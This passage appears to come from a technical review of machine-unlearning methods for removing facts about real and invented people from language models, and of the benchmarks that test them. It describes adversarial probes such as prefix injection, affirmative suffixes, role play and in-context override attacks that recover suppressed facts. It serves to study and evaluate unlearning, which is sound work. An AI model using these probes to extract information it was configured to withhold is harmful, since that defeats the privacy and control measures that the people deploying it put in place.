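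On 20 invented authors, confession produced 300 pairs. About 43% of them matched a fact that the model had learned, and together they recovered 38% of the 400 learned facts. RWKU's approach, in which the model writes freely about the person, produced 4,000 pairs but recovered only 16% of the facts. Kim and colleagues' scoring gives no credit when several short questions together cover one long answer, so the true coverage of confession is probably higher. Filtering cut the confession set from 757 pairs to 300 and raised the share of correct pairs from 23% to about 43%, without changing the share of facts recovered.

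With gradient ascent, the confessed set also gave a better balance between forgetting and retention on these authors than the free-writing set. ROUGE-L recall fell to 37 on the target authors and stayed at 85 on the others. With the free-writing set, recall was 59 on the target authors and 38 on the others, so unlearning reduced recall more for the authors the model should have remembered than for the targets.

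The advantage nearly disappeared on real people. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on the first ten people in RWKU and compared confession with RWKU's own forget set (scores out of 100, direct questions only):

| Method | Forget set | Target score | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| Gradient ascent | RWKU | 6.5 | 34.7 |
| Gradient ascent | Confession | 6.0 | 35.4 |
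| NPO | RWKU | 8.0 | 35.0 |
| NPO | Confession | 8.0 | 35.5 |
| Rejection tuning | RWKU | 52.5 | 52.9 |
| Rejection tuning | Confession | 36.8 | 48.8 |

With gradient ascent and NPO, no target or neighbour score differs by more than one point between the two forget sets, so Kim and colleagues are generous in describing confession as consistently better here. Both methods had already pushed the target scores so low that a better forget set had little left to improve. The neighbour scores had room to improve but stayed about 17 points below the original with either set.

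Rejection tuning, which trains the model to say it doesn't know, is the exception, and the style of the questions may explain much of this. RWKU's forget set for Trump includes questions about what his most significant achievement was and how it affected the world. The confessed set includes a question about his father's full name, which is much closer to RWKU's test questions. A model that learns to refuse essay questions may not refuse short factual ones. The results on the gap-filling probes are consistent with this explanation. Neither set resembles the format of these probes, and confession lowered the score on them only from 45.4 to 43.3.

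### Following the model's associations

The memory-graph method in *From Anchors to Supervision* (April 2026) tries to recover more by using each answer as a cue for the next. It prompts the model about the target ten times and extracts the names and events in the replies. For real people, it keeps those that appear in at least two replies. It then prompts the model about each of these in connection with the target to find further associations. The graph links two items more strongly the more often they appear together in the model's replies.

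The method takes 200 random walks through this graph, favouring strong links and places it has visited less. It turns each link into a short statement and then a question whose answer is the target, such as "Which artist released *Blank Space* in 2014?" (Taylor Swift). Walks that avoid the target produce questions about its neighbours, which some unlearning methods use as a retain set. Building the graph took an average of 88 rounds per real person, compared with 14 for an invented author.

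The tests on real people covered eight celebrities and used Llama 2 7B with LoRA. They compared the memory graph with questions that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia in RWKU's manner, with Choi and colleagues' ELUDe, and with Ma and colleagues' self-questioning:

| Forget set | Gradient ascent: target | Gradient ascent: neighbours | NPO: target | NPO: neighbours | NPO: general quiz (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
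| Before unlearning | 67.8 | 69.0 | 67.8 | 69.0 | 40.6 |
| Memory graph | 53.7 | 63.8 | 33.0 | 40.4 | 16.6 |
| RWKU-style questions | 59.6 | 63.8 | 64.0 | 65.1 | 40.5 |
| ELUDe | 57.0 | 65.4 | 36.9 | 45.3 | 15.3 |
| Self-questioning | 67.5 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 46.6 |

The memory graph removed the most about the target under both methods, without using any outside text. Self-questioning removed almost nothing. Under NPO, though, the neighbour score fell by nearly 29 points while the target score fell by 35, and the model lost more than half of its score on general trivia, so it is hard to accept the claim in *From Anchors to Supervision* that its method preserves overall ability. ELUDe, which uses Wikipedia, did similar damage, so the memory graph looks about as good as an outside source, though neither is very selective.

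The same experiments tested whether errors in the forget set matter. GPT-4 labelled each question-answer pair as correct or incorrect, and the researchers built sets ranging from entirely false to entirely true. Gradient ascent worked about equally well on all of them. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that facts the model never learned cause damage, but the false pairs here came from the model itself, so they probably reflect its own associations. Every answer is also the target's name, and the training lowers only the probability of the answer, so even a question about a song that Swift never released would teach the model not to say "Taylor Swift".

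### Asking again as the model forgets

All of these methods fix the forget set before unlearning starts, whereas Yamashita and colleagues ask the model for new triplets throughout. In every pass, the partly unlearned model lists facts about the target, with the target's name automatically placed at the start of each line. The original model then checks the facts. The method lowers the probability of those that pass and of the longer explanatory sentences, which the original model writes once at the start.

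The evaluation covered only facts that the model had known before unlearning, so every score started at 100%. With gradient ascent, the method reduced the score for facts about the target to zero on both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral kept 84.0% of the tested facts about other people and Llama kept 70.3%, far more than with Wikipedia text or self-written sentences alone.

These are the best figures for selectivity on real people among the methods here, but the test was also easier. The other people were 20 chosen at random rather than people connected to the target, so a model could pass even after losing what it knew about the target's colleagues or films. Yamashita and colleagues also checked the scores every five passes and reported the first point where the target's scores reached zero. A developer handling a real request would have no such test for deciding when to stop.

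Their triplets covered only about 40% of the facts that the model knew about the target. When they supplied a list of relations to ask about, such as birthplace and occupation, coverage rose to nearly 90%. Forgetting was complete in both cases, but the model with better coverage kept more of its knowledge about other people (85.7% instead of 70.3% on Llama). Better coverage seems to make unlearning more precise. When coverage is poor, a developer can still remove the omitted facts by training for longer, but this damages much else, as Kim and colleagues' results would predict.

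Yamashita and colleagues also tried the triplets without the explanatory sentences, and let the process run until the model could no longer produce a valid fact about the target. This would be a natural stopping point for a developer without a test set. But Mistral could still fill in 23.9% of the facts, and Llama 37.6%, when given sentences about the target with a fact missing.

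## How do the unlearning methods work, and how much do they remove?

A developer who wants a model to stop discussing Stephen King can instruct it not to or change the model. Methods that change the model differ mainly in what they train it to produce in place of the facts. In 2024, Jin and colleagues compared six methods by removing knowledge of 100 of RWKU's famous people, one person at a time. The table gives ROUGE-L recall, from 0 to 100, over all the probes about the target person. A lower score means more forgetting.

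| Method | What it does | Llama 3 8B | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 79.6 | 51.8 |
| Instruction | Tells the model to feign ignorance | 12.8 | 36.0 |
| NPO | Makes true text less likely, with a force that fades | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| Rejection tuning | Trains the model to refuse | 33.1 | 51.7 |
| Activation steering | Shifts the model's internal state while it answers | 34.8 | – |
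| Gradient ascent | Makes true text less likely, with a force that does not fade | 41.9 | 21.6 |
| DPO | Trains the model to prefer an invented biography | 41.9 | 26.6 |

NPO did best among the methods that alter Llama 3's parameters, but a third of the original score remained. The ranking depends heavily on the model. Gradient ascent tied for last on Llama 3 but came first on Phi-3, where rejection tuning had no effect. Jin and colleagues searched for a suitable learning rate (the size of each training step) for every method, from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$, so some of the differences may come from the learning rates rather than the methods.

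### Instructions and steering

For the instruction, Jin and colleagues put a short text before every question, telling the model to answer "as if you never knew about it" and to keep the unlearning secret. The model's parameters don't change. The printed sample answers are about other celebrities rather than King, but they give a fair idea of the behaviour. When asked which reality show Mark Cuban appears on, Llama 3 replied that it wasn't familiar with him being part of any. However, it still correctly gave 1930 as Warren Buffett's birth year. When asked who recorded "You Oughta Know", it answered Madonna instead of Alanis Morissette.

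This method relies on the model's ability to follow instructions. In Jin and colleagues' results, it lowered Phi-3's score by nearly a third, from 51.8 to 36.0, although they write that it had almost no effect. Most of the drop came from the adversarial probes, while the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences barely changed.

An instruction to withhold facts may be enough for a company that controls every prompt its model receives. But anyone who can run the model without the instruction gets all the facts back, and a user may be able to override it. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar instruction about little-known people on Llama 2 7B and scored how well the model withheld facts about them. It scored 82.9 out of 100 on plain questions, but 5.0 when the researchers first showed it up to 100 ordinary questions and answers about other people.

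They also trained a copy of the model to give, without the instruction, the answers the original gave with it. Under the same attack, that copy scored 89.5. Training the behaviour into the parameters therefore made it much harder to undo, although the copy also wrongly refused some unrelated questions.

Steering works on activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes text. Jin and colleagues ran the model on two prompts. One tells it that it knows King very well and should be accurate, and the other that it doesn't know him at all and may fabricate. They subtracted one set of activations from the other:

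$$h_{\text{control}} = h_{\text{novice}} - h_{\text{expert}}$$

They then used this difference, at a strength of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5, to shift the model's activations while it answered. Like an instruction, this leaves the parameters unchanged. The target score on Llama 3 fell to 34.8, but the neighbour score fell by more than half. The difference probably captures a general readiness to make things up at least as much as ignorance of King, since the novice prompt instructs the model to make things up.

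### Gradient ascent and why it runs away

Gradient ascent does change the parameters. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ stand for how likely a model with parameters $\theta$ is to produce the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over the forget set. The method then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

For King, the text is a short biography that the model itself wrote, with his birth in Portland, Maine, his marriage to Tabitha Spruce and the success of *Carrie*. Training makes every token of it less likely, including ordinary words such as "born" and "the". Eldan and Russinovich had avoided the method for this reason.

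The results on Llama 3 were patchy. After gradient ascent on Mark Cuban, the model gave his birthplace as "Indiana" instead of Pittsburgh but still named *Shark Tank* as his television show. It could also still name the school Taylor Swift had attended.

More training would remove more, but the method has no natural end, because its loss is a log-probability, which falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the outcome catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to remove 1% of TOFU's invented authors, forgetting was best at the sixth training step and then got drastically worse. The model drifted so far from the original that it produced gibberish. Stopping early would help, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

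### Why NPO's push fades

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization as a replacement for the gradient ascent loss. It compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient ascent one multiplied by a weight,

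$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the text becomes less likely than it was in the original model. The positive number $\beta$ controls how quickly it shrinks.

Suppose the original model gives "Portland" a probability of 0.8 after "Stephen King was born in", and that $\beta$ is 1. Training lowers the score that the model assigns to "Portland" before it converts scores into probabilities. With gradient ascent, the push on that score has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the current probability. With NPO, it is $W(1 - p)$:

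| Probability of "Portland" | Gradient ascent: push | NPO: weight $W$ | NPO: push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.0008 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

By the last row, the model has almost no chance of outputting "Portland". Gradient ascent still pushes five times as hard as it did at the start, but this only changes parameters that the model uses for other things. NPO's push has dropped to a hundredth of its initial size.

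A smaller $\beta$ makes the weight fade more slowly, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. But the text to be forgotten is usually a whole passage, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 100 tokens becomes half as likely, the ratio in the formula is $0.5^{100}$, and even with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is only about 0.002.

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model that sorts inputs into two classes. The distance from the original parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof requires the examples to overlap very little with one another. Facts about one person surely overlap more than that, so the evidence for language models is experimental. When the researchers removed 5% of TOFU's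 authors from Llama 2 7B, only methods that used NPO came close enough to the retrained model to pass TOFU's statistical test. When they removed 10%, NPO with an added loss on the retain set was the only method that passed while preserving most of the model's general ability. Moderate training on the retain set also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training preserves the usual form of an answer, so that only the facts in it change.

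RWKU allows no retain set, so Jin and colleagues used NPO without one. They also left out the factor $2/\beta$, which makes little difference because their training procedure rescales its steps automatically. NPO reduced the score to 26.2 on Llama 3 and 23.8 on Phi-3, the most consistent result of the six methods.

Some of its sample answers replace the person with someone else. Taylor Swift became "Taylor Lautner, not Taylor Swift", Mark Cuban became Mark Zuckerberg, and Conrad Hilton's great-granddaughter became Paris Bennett, a contestant on *American Idol*. The forget set repeats each person's full name, so one plausible explanation is that training makes "Swift" unlikely after "Taylor", and the model names another famous Taylor instead. If so, a model that has unlearned Stephen King might name Stephen Hawking. Changing the name doesn't always hide the fact, however. The answer about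 Taylor Lautner still correctly named Swift's school.

### Teaching a replacement answer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of texts, one to prefer ($y_w$) and one to avoid ($y_l$). Jin and colleagues had the model write both. The text to avoid is its ordinary biography of King. For the preferred text, they told the model that it didn't know King at all and asked it to make up a biography. If $r(y)$ is the probability of a text $y$ under the current model divided by its probability under the original one, the loss is

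$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log r(y_w) - \beta \log r(y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Without the term for the preferred text, this is NPO apart from a constant factor.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so a model can reduce it by making the invented biography more likely while leaving the true one nearly as likely as before. This may partly explain why DPO removed less than NPO on both models. After DPO, Llama 3 gave Warren Buffett's birth year as 1920 instead of 1930 and attributed "You Oughta Know" to "AlanisNashe", but it still gave Cuban's birthplace and Swift's school correctly. Even where DPO works, it is a poor fit for real people, because users get confident false statements about them.

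Rejection tuning avoids that problem by training the model to refuse questions about the person. The model writes the questions, and Jin and colleagues pair each with one of TOFU's 100 refusals, then fine-tune the model on the pairs in the usual way. One question about King is which fictional town in Maine appears in many of his stories, and the model learns to reply that it doesn't have that information. Another is which King novel became a 1986 film loosely based on *Richard III*. No such novel exists, so the training set also contains refusals that would have been correct before any unlearning.

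On Llama 3, the score fell to 33.1, mostly because the model refused to answer direct questions. It still filled in most blanks in sentences correctly, and it completed a sentence about Cuban's birthplace with "Pittsburgh". This result may also be unusually good, since Phi-3's score hardly changed, from 51.8 to 51.7, and Kim and colleagues later found no effect on Llama 2 with the same kind of questions.

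Removing several people together was harder. Jin and colleagues tried groups of 10 to 50 people on Llama 3, with smaller training steps to avoid damage. With these steps, DPO and NPO left the scores on both targets and neighbours roughly unchanged. With gradient ascent, the model began to collapse at 30 people. Rejection tuning was the most stable method, probably because it is ordinary fine-tuning towards fluent text and doesn't force any probability down without limit.

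### Which parameters to change

All the trained methods in the first table adjust every parameter. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), gradient ascent and the other methods lost much of their effect. NPO lowered Llama 3's score only to 69.7, compared with 26.2 when it trained all parameters. DPO lowered it to 69.5 and rejection tuning to 60.5. On Phi-3, DPO with LoRA left the score at 50.3, almost the original value.

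Neighbour knowledge mostly declined less with LoRA too, so LoRA may just be a milder form of unlearning. But in *From Anchors to Supervision*, NPO with LoRA halved Llama 2's target score. Explaining the result therefore also requires knowing the strength and length of training.

A model's layers process text one after another. Jin and colleagues tested whether it matters which layers are trained by training four adjacent layers of Llama 3 at a time and freezing the rest. Training the earliest layers removed the most knowledge about the target, and they report that it left neighbour knowledge unaffected. That can't be true of DPO, because all its plotted neighbour scores are below 30, compared with 90.7 in the original model.

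They offer two explanations. Early layers may store more of the facts, or training there may distort the meaning of key words such as the person's name. If training only stops the model from recognising "Stephen King", the facts about him could still be intact in later layers, and referring to him another way might bring them out.

### Borrowing other people's facts

Liu and colleagues returned to the idea behind the Harry Potter experiment, which was to train the model on the predictions of a version that lacks the knowledge. Their method obtains those predictions by changing the person's name. One of their targets is the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, born in 1819 in Rantzau. The procedure has five steps:

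1. In a text about Wattenbach, replace his name with that of an obscure or made-up person, such as Paul Marston.
2. Ask the original model to continue the passage using what it knows about Marston, and record the probabilities of the next token.
3. Wherever the model predicts Marston's name, move that probability back to Wattenbach's.
4. Repeat this with 20 different names and average the results.
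5. Fine-tune the model to make the averaged predictions when it reads the original text with Wattenbach's name.

If $p_i$ is the prediction obtained with name $i$ after the third step, the training goal is

$$\hat{p}(Y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(Y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the text so far, $Y$ the next token and $N$ the number of names. Liu and colleagues justify this with a causal argument. Knowledge about Wattenbach influences both what a text about him says and how it continues. By averaging over what the model would write about other people, they estimate the continuation that the words alone would suggest. Since only his name changes, the model should keep its other knowledge in the passage, such as the fact that Rantzau is in Holstein.

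Averaging also makes the model more likely to answer that it doesn't know. If the model gives a different birthplace 60% probability under each of the 20 names, no town gets more than 3% in the average, and a reply such as "I don't know" can become the most likely. With a single name, the model tends to make up a biography instead. After unlearning the Renaissance historian and poet Benedetto Varchi, the one-name version described him as a Swiss-Italian physician, while the 20-name version replied with an apology that it couldn't find anyone by that name.

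Changing the name back also matters. Without that step, a model trained to forget the actress Dany Robin using facts about Donald Trump gave her birth name as "Donald John Trump".

To test all this, Liu and colleagues built WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning), which has 100 real people. Llama 2 7B had to answer at least four questions about each of them correctly. The set has 476 questions about the targets, 1,826 about subjects linked from their Wikipedia pages and 493 about celebrities whom the model should remember. GPT-4 judged the answers about the targets, with these results on a scale of 0 to 1:

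| Method | Withholds the facts | Quality of the answer | Says the information is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| NPO | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Instruction | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Instruction trained into the weights | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Demoting the true token | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Name substitution as in the Potter study | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Improved substitution, one name | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
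| Improved substitution, 20 names | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

"Demoting the true token" trains the model to copy its own predictions on the target's page, with 10 subtracted from the score of each token that actually comes next. This makes the true token about 22,000 times less likely relative to any other token, while the alternatives keep their order. The Potter row uses Liu and colleagues' reconstruction of Eldan and Russinovich's method. It leaves out the reinforced copy of the model used in the original, so it may understate the original method's effect.

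Nearly every method withheld the facts, but the methods differed in what the model mostly produced instead. After gradient ascent, the model answered the question about Varchi with a string of single letters. After NPO, it switched to Pope Benedict XVI, another person with a similar name. NPO's low quality score is less certain, because a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, gave it 0.55. Both judges ranked the 20-name version first for quality.

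The method needs no retain set, and training on two GPUs takes less than ten minutes on average. It worked about as well with invented biographies as with real ones, so a developer wouldn't need to feed the model real personal details again.

In TOFU, the one-name version matched the retrained model better than the 20-name version did. So a developer who prefers a model that admits ignorance has to accept a weaker match to the retrained model.

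None of this shows the method would work on King. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone whose Wikipedia page had 2,000 or more views a month, because facts about celebrities connect to too many other things to remove without damaging the model. Changing only King's name would also hide very little in a passage that mentions *Carrie*, *The Shining* and *Misery*. In TOFU, Liu and colleagues had to replace book titles too, for example changing *Shale Stories* to *Slate Tales*. Doing the same for King might weaken what the model knows about the films based on his books.

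### Rewarding answers that reveal nothing

In January 2026, Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci introduced PURGE in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*. It uses a different kind of training, in which the model generates its own answers and receives a reward for each. The researchers first have the model answer RWKU's rejection-tuning questions about the target. GPT-4 then extracts names and concepts from the answers, and the researchers check them and keep the 50 that best describe the person as a list of forbidden items. In training, an answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains none of these items and 0 if it contains any.

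For every question, the model writes a group of answers, and the training compares them with one another. An answer with reward $r$ receives the advantage

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

with both statistics taken over the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers about King and two avoid every forbidden item. Those two each get an advantage of about +1.73, and the other six get −0.58. A further penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

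If all eight answers mention *The Shining*, however, every reward is 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. This is likely to happen often at the start, when the model still talks freely about King. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried to solve this in July by giving partial credit. One of their rewards depends on the number of forbidden mentions $m$:

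$$r = e^{-m/\tau}$$

At the best setting found, $\tau = 0.5$, an answer with one mention gets a reward of 0.135 and an answer with two gets 0.018. The difference is small, but dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies it, so the model can learn even when every answer in the group reveals something.

Their other reward also depends on which items appear. They link related items in a network and use PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, to weight each one by how central it is to the target. In King's network, his own name has the greatest weight, and *The Shining* and *The Stand* rank near the top. The reward is 1 minus the total weight of the forbidden items in the answer, with a minimum of 0. Their best version spreads the weights more evenly, because ordinary PageRank puts nearly all the weight on the first two or three items.

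On 20 of RWKU's people, this version removed about as much from Phi-3 in 500 training steps as the all-or-nothing reward did in 1,500. Zaradoukas and colleagues write that both of their rewards consistently beat the all-or-nothing one, but after 1,500 steps the count-based reward scored slightly worse than it on all three types of target probe. The evidence that the best reward works faster is stronger than the evidence that it achieves a better final result, because it was ahead by only about two points on average, while results for individual people typically varied by 14 to 19 points around the mean.

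Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that a model rewarded for avoiding certain words could learn to describe King without using any item on the list, or could keep the facts but never state them. Their mathematical analysis doesn't rule this out, since it concerns only how often forbidden items appear. In the version they consider realistic, it guarantees only that, in the long run, the model reveals no more than the original did.

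### Which scores can be compared

All three sets of RWKU experiments used Phi-3 Mini, so their results should be directly comparable. The table below uses the simple average of the three types of target probe, so Jin and colleagues' figures differ slightly from those in the first table, where adversarial probes count for more because there are more of them.

| Method | Jin and colleagues, 2024 | Zaradoukas and colleagues, January 2026 | Zaradoukas and colleagues, July 2026 |
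|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 50.1 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Instruction | 37.3 | 50.0 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 19.5 | 51.3 | – |
| DPO | 24.7 | 54.6 | – |
| NPO | 22.2 | 30.7 | – |
| Rejection tuning | 49.9 | 49.6 | – |
| All-or-nothing reward | – | 44.4 | 38.2 |
| Count-based reward | – | – | 39.3 |
| Weighted reward | – | – | 36.2 |

Gradient ascent removed most of the tested knowledge in 2024 experiments but almost none in January 2026 experiments on the same model and benchmark. DPO's results changed just as much. Different settings probably explain the change. Jin and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method, while Zaradoukas and colleagues used default values for the older ones. PURGE's lead over gradient ascent in the January experiments is therefore weak evidence of which is better when both are well tuned.

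Even there, NPO beat PURGE, cutting the average by 43% compared with PURGE's 17%. Zaradoukas and colleagues attribute this to NPO's larger forget set of about 298,000 tokens per person, which is 22 times the size of PURGE's. They present the smaller set as more efficient, but its size doesn't show how much computation training takes, because PURGE also has to generate new answers throughout. Their experiments took about 350 hours on one H200, a powerful graphics processor.

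The July scores look better than the January ones, but they cover 20 people who may have been easier to forget, and the starting score is seven points higher. Something also seems wrong with the July measurements of the original model. Its fluency score is 33.8, while every unlearned version scores about 132, and in January the original model scored 133.6. The researchers may have calculated the original model's July scores differently. The claim that the best reward reduced target scores by 40% depends on those scores, but comparisons between the three rewards don't.

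## Which questions bring the forgotten facts back?

An average over all the questions about a person can hide large differences between kinds of question. The table puts one fact, that Stephen King has published novels as Richard Bachman, into a direct question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and the nine adversarial forms that Jin and colleagues defined for RWKU. Some wordings are close to RWKU's own, and the others follow its definitions.

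| Form | Example | What a correct answer would suggest | Clues and guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What pseudonym has Stephen King published under? | The model can state the fact on request | Few |
| Fill in the blank | Stephen King has published under the pseudonym ___ | The model can complete a familiar sentence | The rest of the sentence may narrow the answer |
| Prefix injection | You must answer this. What pseudonym… | A habit of refusing was hiding the fact | Few |
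| Affirmative suffix | …published under? Sure, here is the answer: | The same | Few |
| Role play | As a historian of horror fiction, tell me… | The fact comes out when the model plays an expert | Few |
| Multiple choice | Richard Bachman, Robert Galbraith, Mark Twain or George Orwell? | The model recognises the right answer | One in four by luck, more by ruling out other writers' pen names |
| Reverse query | Who published novels as Richard Bachman? | The link survives in the other direction | King is an easy guess for a bestselling novelist |
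| Synonyms | What nom de plume did the author of *The Stand* use? | The fact doesn't depend on the usual wording | Few, but the model must also know who wrote *The Stand* |
| Background hint | A sentence about King's National Medal of Arts, then the question | The model needed a reminder of who King is | The hint may narrow the answer |
| Worked example | A solved question about King's first novel, then the question | The model follows a pattern of answering | The example may give away a related fact |
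| Another language | ¿Con qué seudónimo ha publicado Stephen King? | The unlearning did not fully carry over to Spanish | Few |

Stephen King's pseudonym makes a good test because a model that doesn't know it is unlikely to guess "Richard Bachman". Other RWKU facts are easier to guess. One fill-in-the-blank question gives Mark Cuban's birthplace as ___, Pennsylvania, and a model that had never heard of him might well answer Pittsburgh.

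Unlike the table, RWKU doesn't ask for the same fact in every form. Its printed adversarial questions for King ask about his pseudonym, his breakthrough novel, the state he was born in and the author of *Lord of the Flies*. The forms also overlap. The printed examples of prefix injection, for King and for the singer Alanis Morissette, both ask for the person's name, so they are also reverse queries. A difference in score between two forms may come partly from the facts being asked for rather than from the form.

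### Refusing, answering wrongly and not knowing

The next table shows the six methods' scores on Llama 3 8B for each kind of probe. Each score is a percentage of the original model's score, because the original model was already better at filling in blanks than at answering questions.

| Method | Blanks | Direct questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
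| Instruction | 26.2 (31%) | 1.9 (2%) | 10.3 (13%) |
| Activation steering | 29.8 (35%) | 33.6 (44%) | 37.8 (49%) |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 (46%) | 31.6 (41%) | 46.7 (60%) |
| DPO | 46.3 (54%) | 38.5 (50%) | 41.6 (54%) |
| NPO | 33.4 (39%) | 21.0 (27%) | 24.8 (32%) |
| Rejection tuning | 72.7 (85%) | 13.4 (18%) | 22.8 (29%) |

Among the methods that change the model's parameters, rejection tuning ranks first at suppressing facts on direct questions and last on fill-in-the-blank sentences. It trains the model only to refuse questions, and a sentence with a gap doesn't look much like a question. A response of "I don't know" from this model is therefore very weak evidence that the fact is gone.

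After gradient ascent, the model gives wrong answers more often. It may have lost the facts, or training may only have made the usual answer less likely when the question is asked in the usual way. The model kept 60% of its original score on adversarial questions and 41% on direct ones, so the second explanation probably accounts for a good part of the failures. The 15-point gap doesn't measure how many facts were recovered, though, because the two sets ask about different facts and some adversarial formats make the answer easier to guess.

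After unlearning with NPO, rewording the questions brought back fewer facts, at least on Llama 3, although the model sometimes still gave the right fact under another celebrity's name.

Raw scores can also make adversarial wording look more effective than it is. In the January 2026 experiments of Zaradoukas and colleagues, Phi-3 Mini scored 42.2 on direct questions and 48.1 on adversarial ones after unlearning with their reward-based method. The original model had scored 52.3 and 60.1, so about 80% of each score remained and the adversarial wording brought out nothing extra. The researchers call the method robust against eight of the nine forms, but this means only that scores on those eight fell below the original model's, which is a low bar.

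A model that had never learned about King should fail on every kind of probe, apart from lucky guesses. The instruction method comes closest to this pattern, with the lowest score in all three columns, even though it changes no parameters and the model still has every fact it had before. So low scores on all three kinds of probe can't show that a model has forgotten someone.

Fill-in-the-blank questions still bring back more facts than direct questions do for at least one newer method. After Singh and colleagues applied their method to ten people, the model could still produce 16.3% of the answers to fill-in-the-blank questions and 6.1% of the answers to direct questions, as scored by their strict rule. With twenty people and the same settings, these figures rose to 20.4% and 16.9%.

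### The forms that recovered the most

Jin and colleagues found that four of the nine forms were especially effective on Llama 3: prefix injection, affirmative suffix, multiple choice and reverse query. Prefixes and suffixes push the model to begin an answer, so they should work best when the model still has the fact and only avoids stating it. Yet among the methods that change the model's parameters, rejection tuning held up best under adversarial questions. The tuned model refused to give the stage name of Curtis James Jackson III (50 Cent) even when the question ended with a phrase introducing the accurate response.

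Multiple choice asks for less, because the model only has to recognise the answer. Suppose it knows a share $k$ of the facts and guesses evenly among $n$ options on the rest. Its expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{ns - 1}{n - 1}.$$

With four options, a score of 40% would mean, after correcting for guessing, that the model knows only about 20% of the facts. This correction assumes that the wrong options are equally tempting, which they often aren't. A model guessing at random would score about 25%, so one that scores well below that is either broken or still able to tell which option to avoid.

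*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) gives the clearest case of recovery by multiple choice, and guessing can't explain it. The paper introduced GEMMU, a benchmark for models that take both images and text. It covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, and its scores are averages over these four groups, so none is specific to people. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer that it didn't know, a form of rejection tuning, and then asked it text questions about the targets. Its score fell from 59.5 to 13.7 on free answers and from 78.4 to 38.9 on fill-in-the-blank questions, but on multiple choice it went from 86.3 to 86.4. A test that used only free answers would have shown substantial forgetting, although the model could pick out the right answer as often as before.

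Scores on reverse queries are more suspect, because the answer is always the famous person and the question may contain part of the name. One RWKU question asks for the great-granddaughter of Conrad Hilton. After unlearning with NPO, Llama 3 wrongly answered "Paris Bennett" in a sentence that repeated Conrad Hilton's name. "Paris" and "Hilton" appear in the right order, so the answer gets full ROUGE-L recall, as if the model had named Paris Hilton.

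### Showing a picture instead of a name

GEMMU also asks about each target in two ways. One question shows a picture and doesn't rely on the name, while the other gives the name in text and no picture. For one method, the results could hardly be further apart. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random direction and holds its activations on other material in place. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on new pictures and questions about the targets:

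| Type of question | With a picture: before | After RMU | In text: before | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.82 | 2.48 | 86.32 | 83.91 |
| Fill in the blank | 82.61 | 1.66 | 78.37 | 76.88 |
| Free answer (ROUGE-L) | 42.11 | 4.02 | 59.49 | 59.22 |

The method cut the link between the picture and the facts but left the facts almost untouched. Testing the model only with photographs would suggest that it had forgotten the targets nearly completely. The score of 2.48 is also far below what blind guessing would give with four options, or even ten, so the model isn't behaving like one that just doesn't recognise the picture.

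General damage doesn't explain the result either. On pictures of concepts the model was supposed to keep, its multiple-choice score fell only from 86.69 to 84.34. RMU had much the same effect on a second model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose multiple-choice score fell from 74.86 to 4.54 with pictures but only from 79.89 to 74.11 in text.

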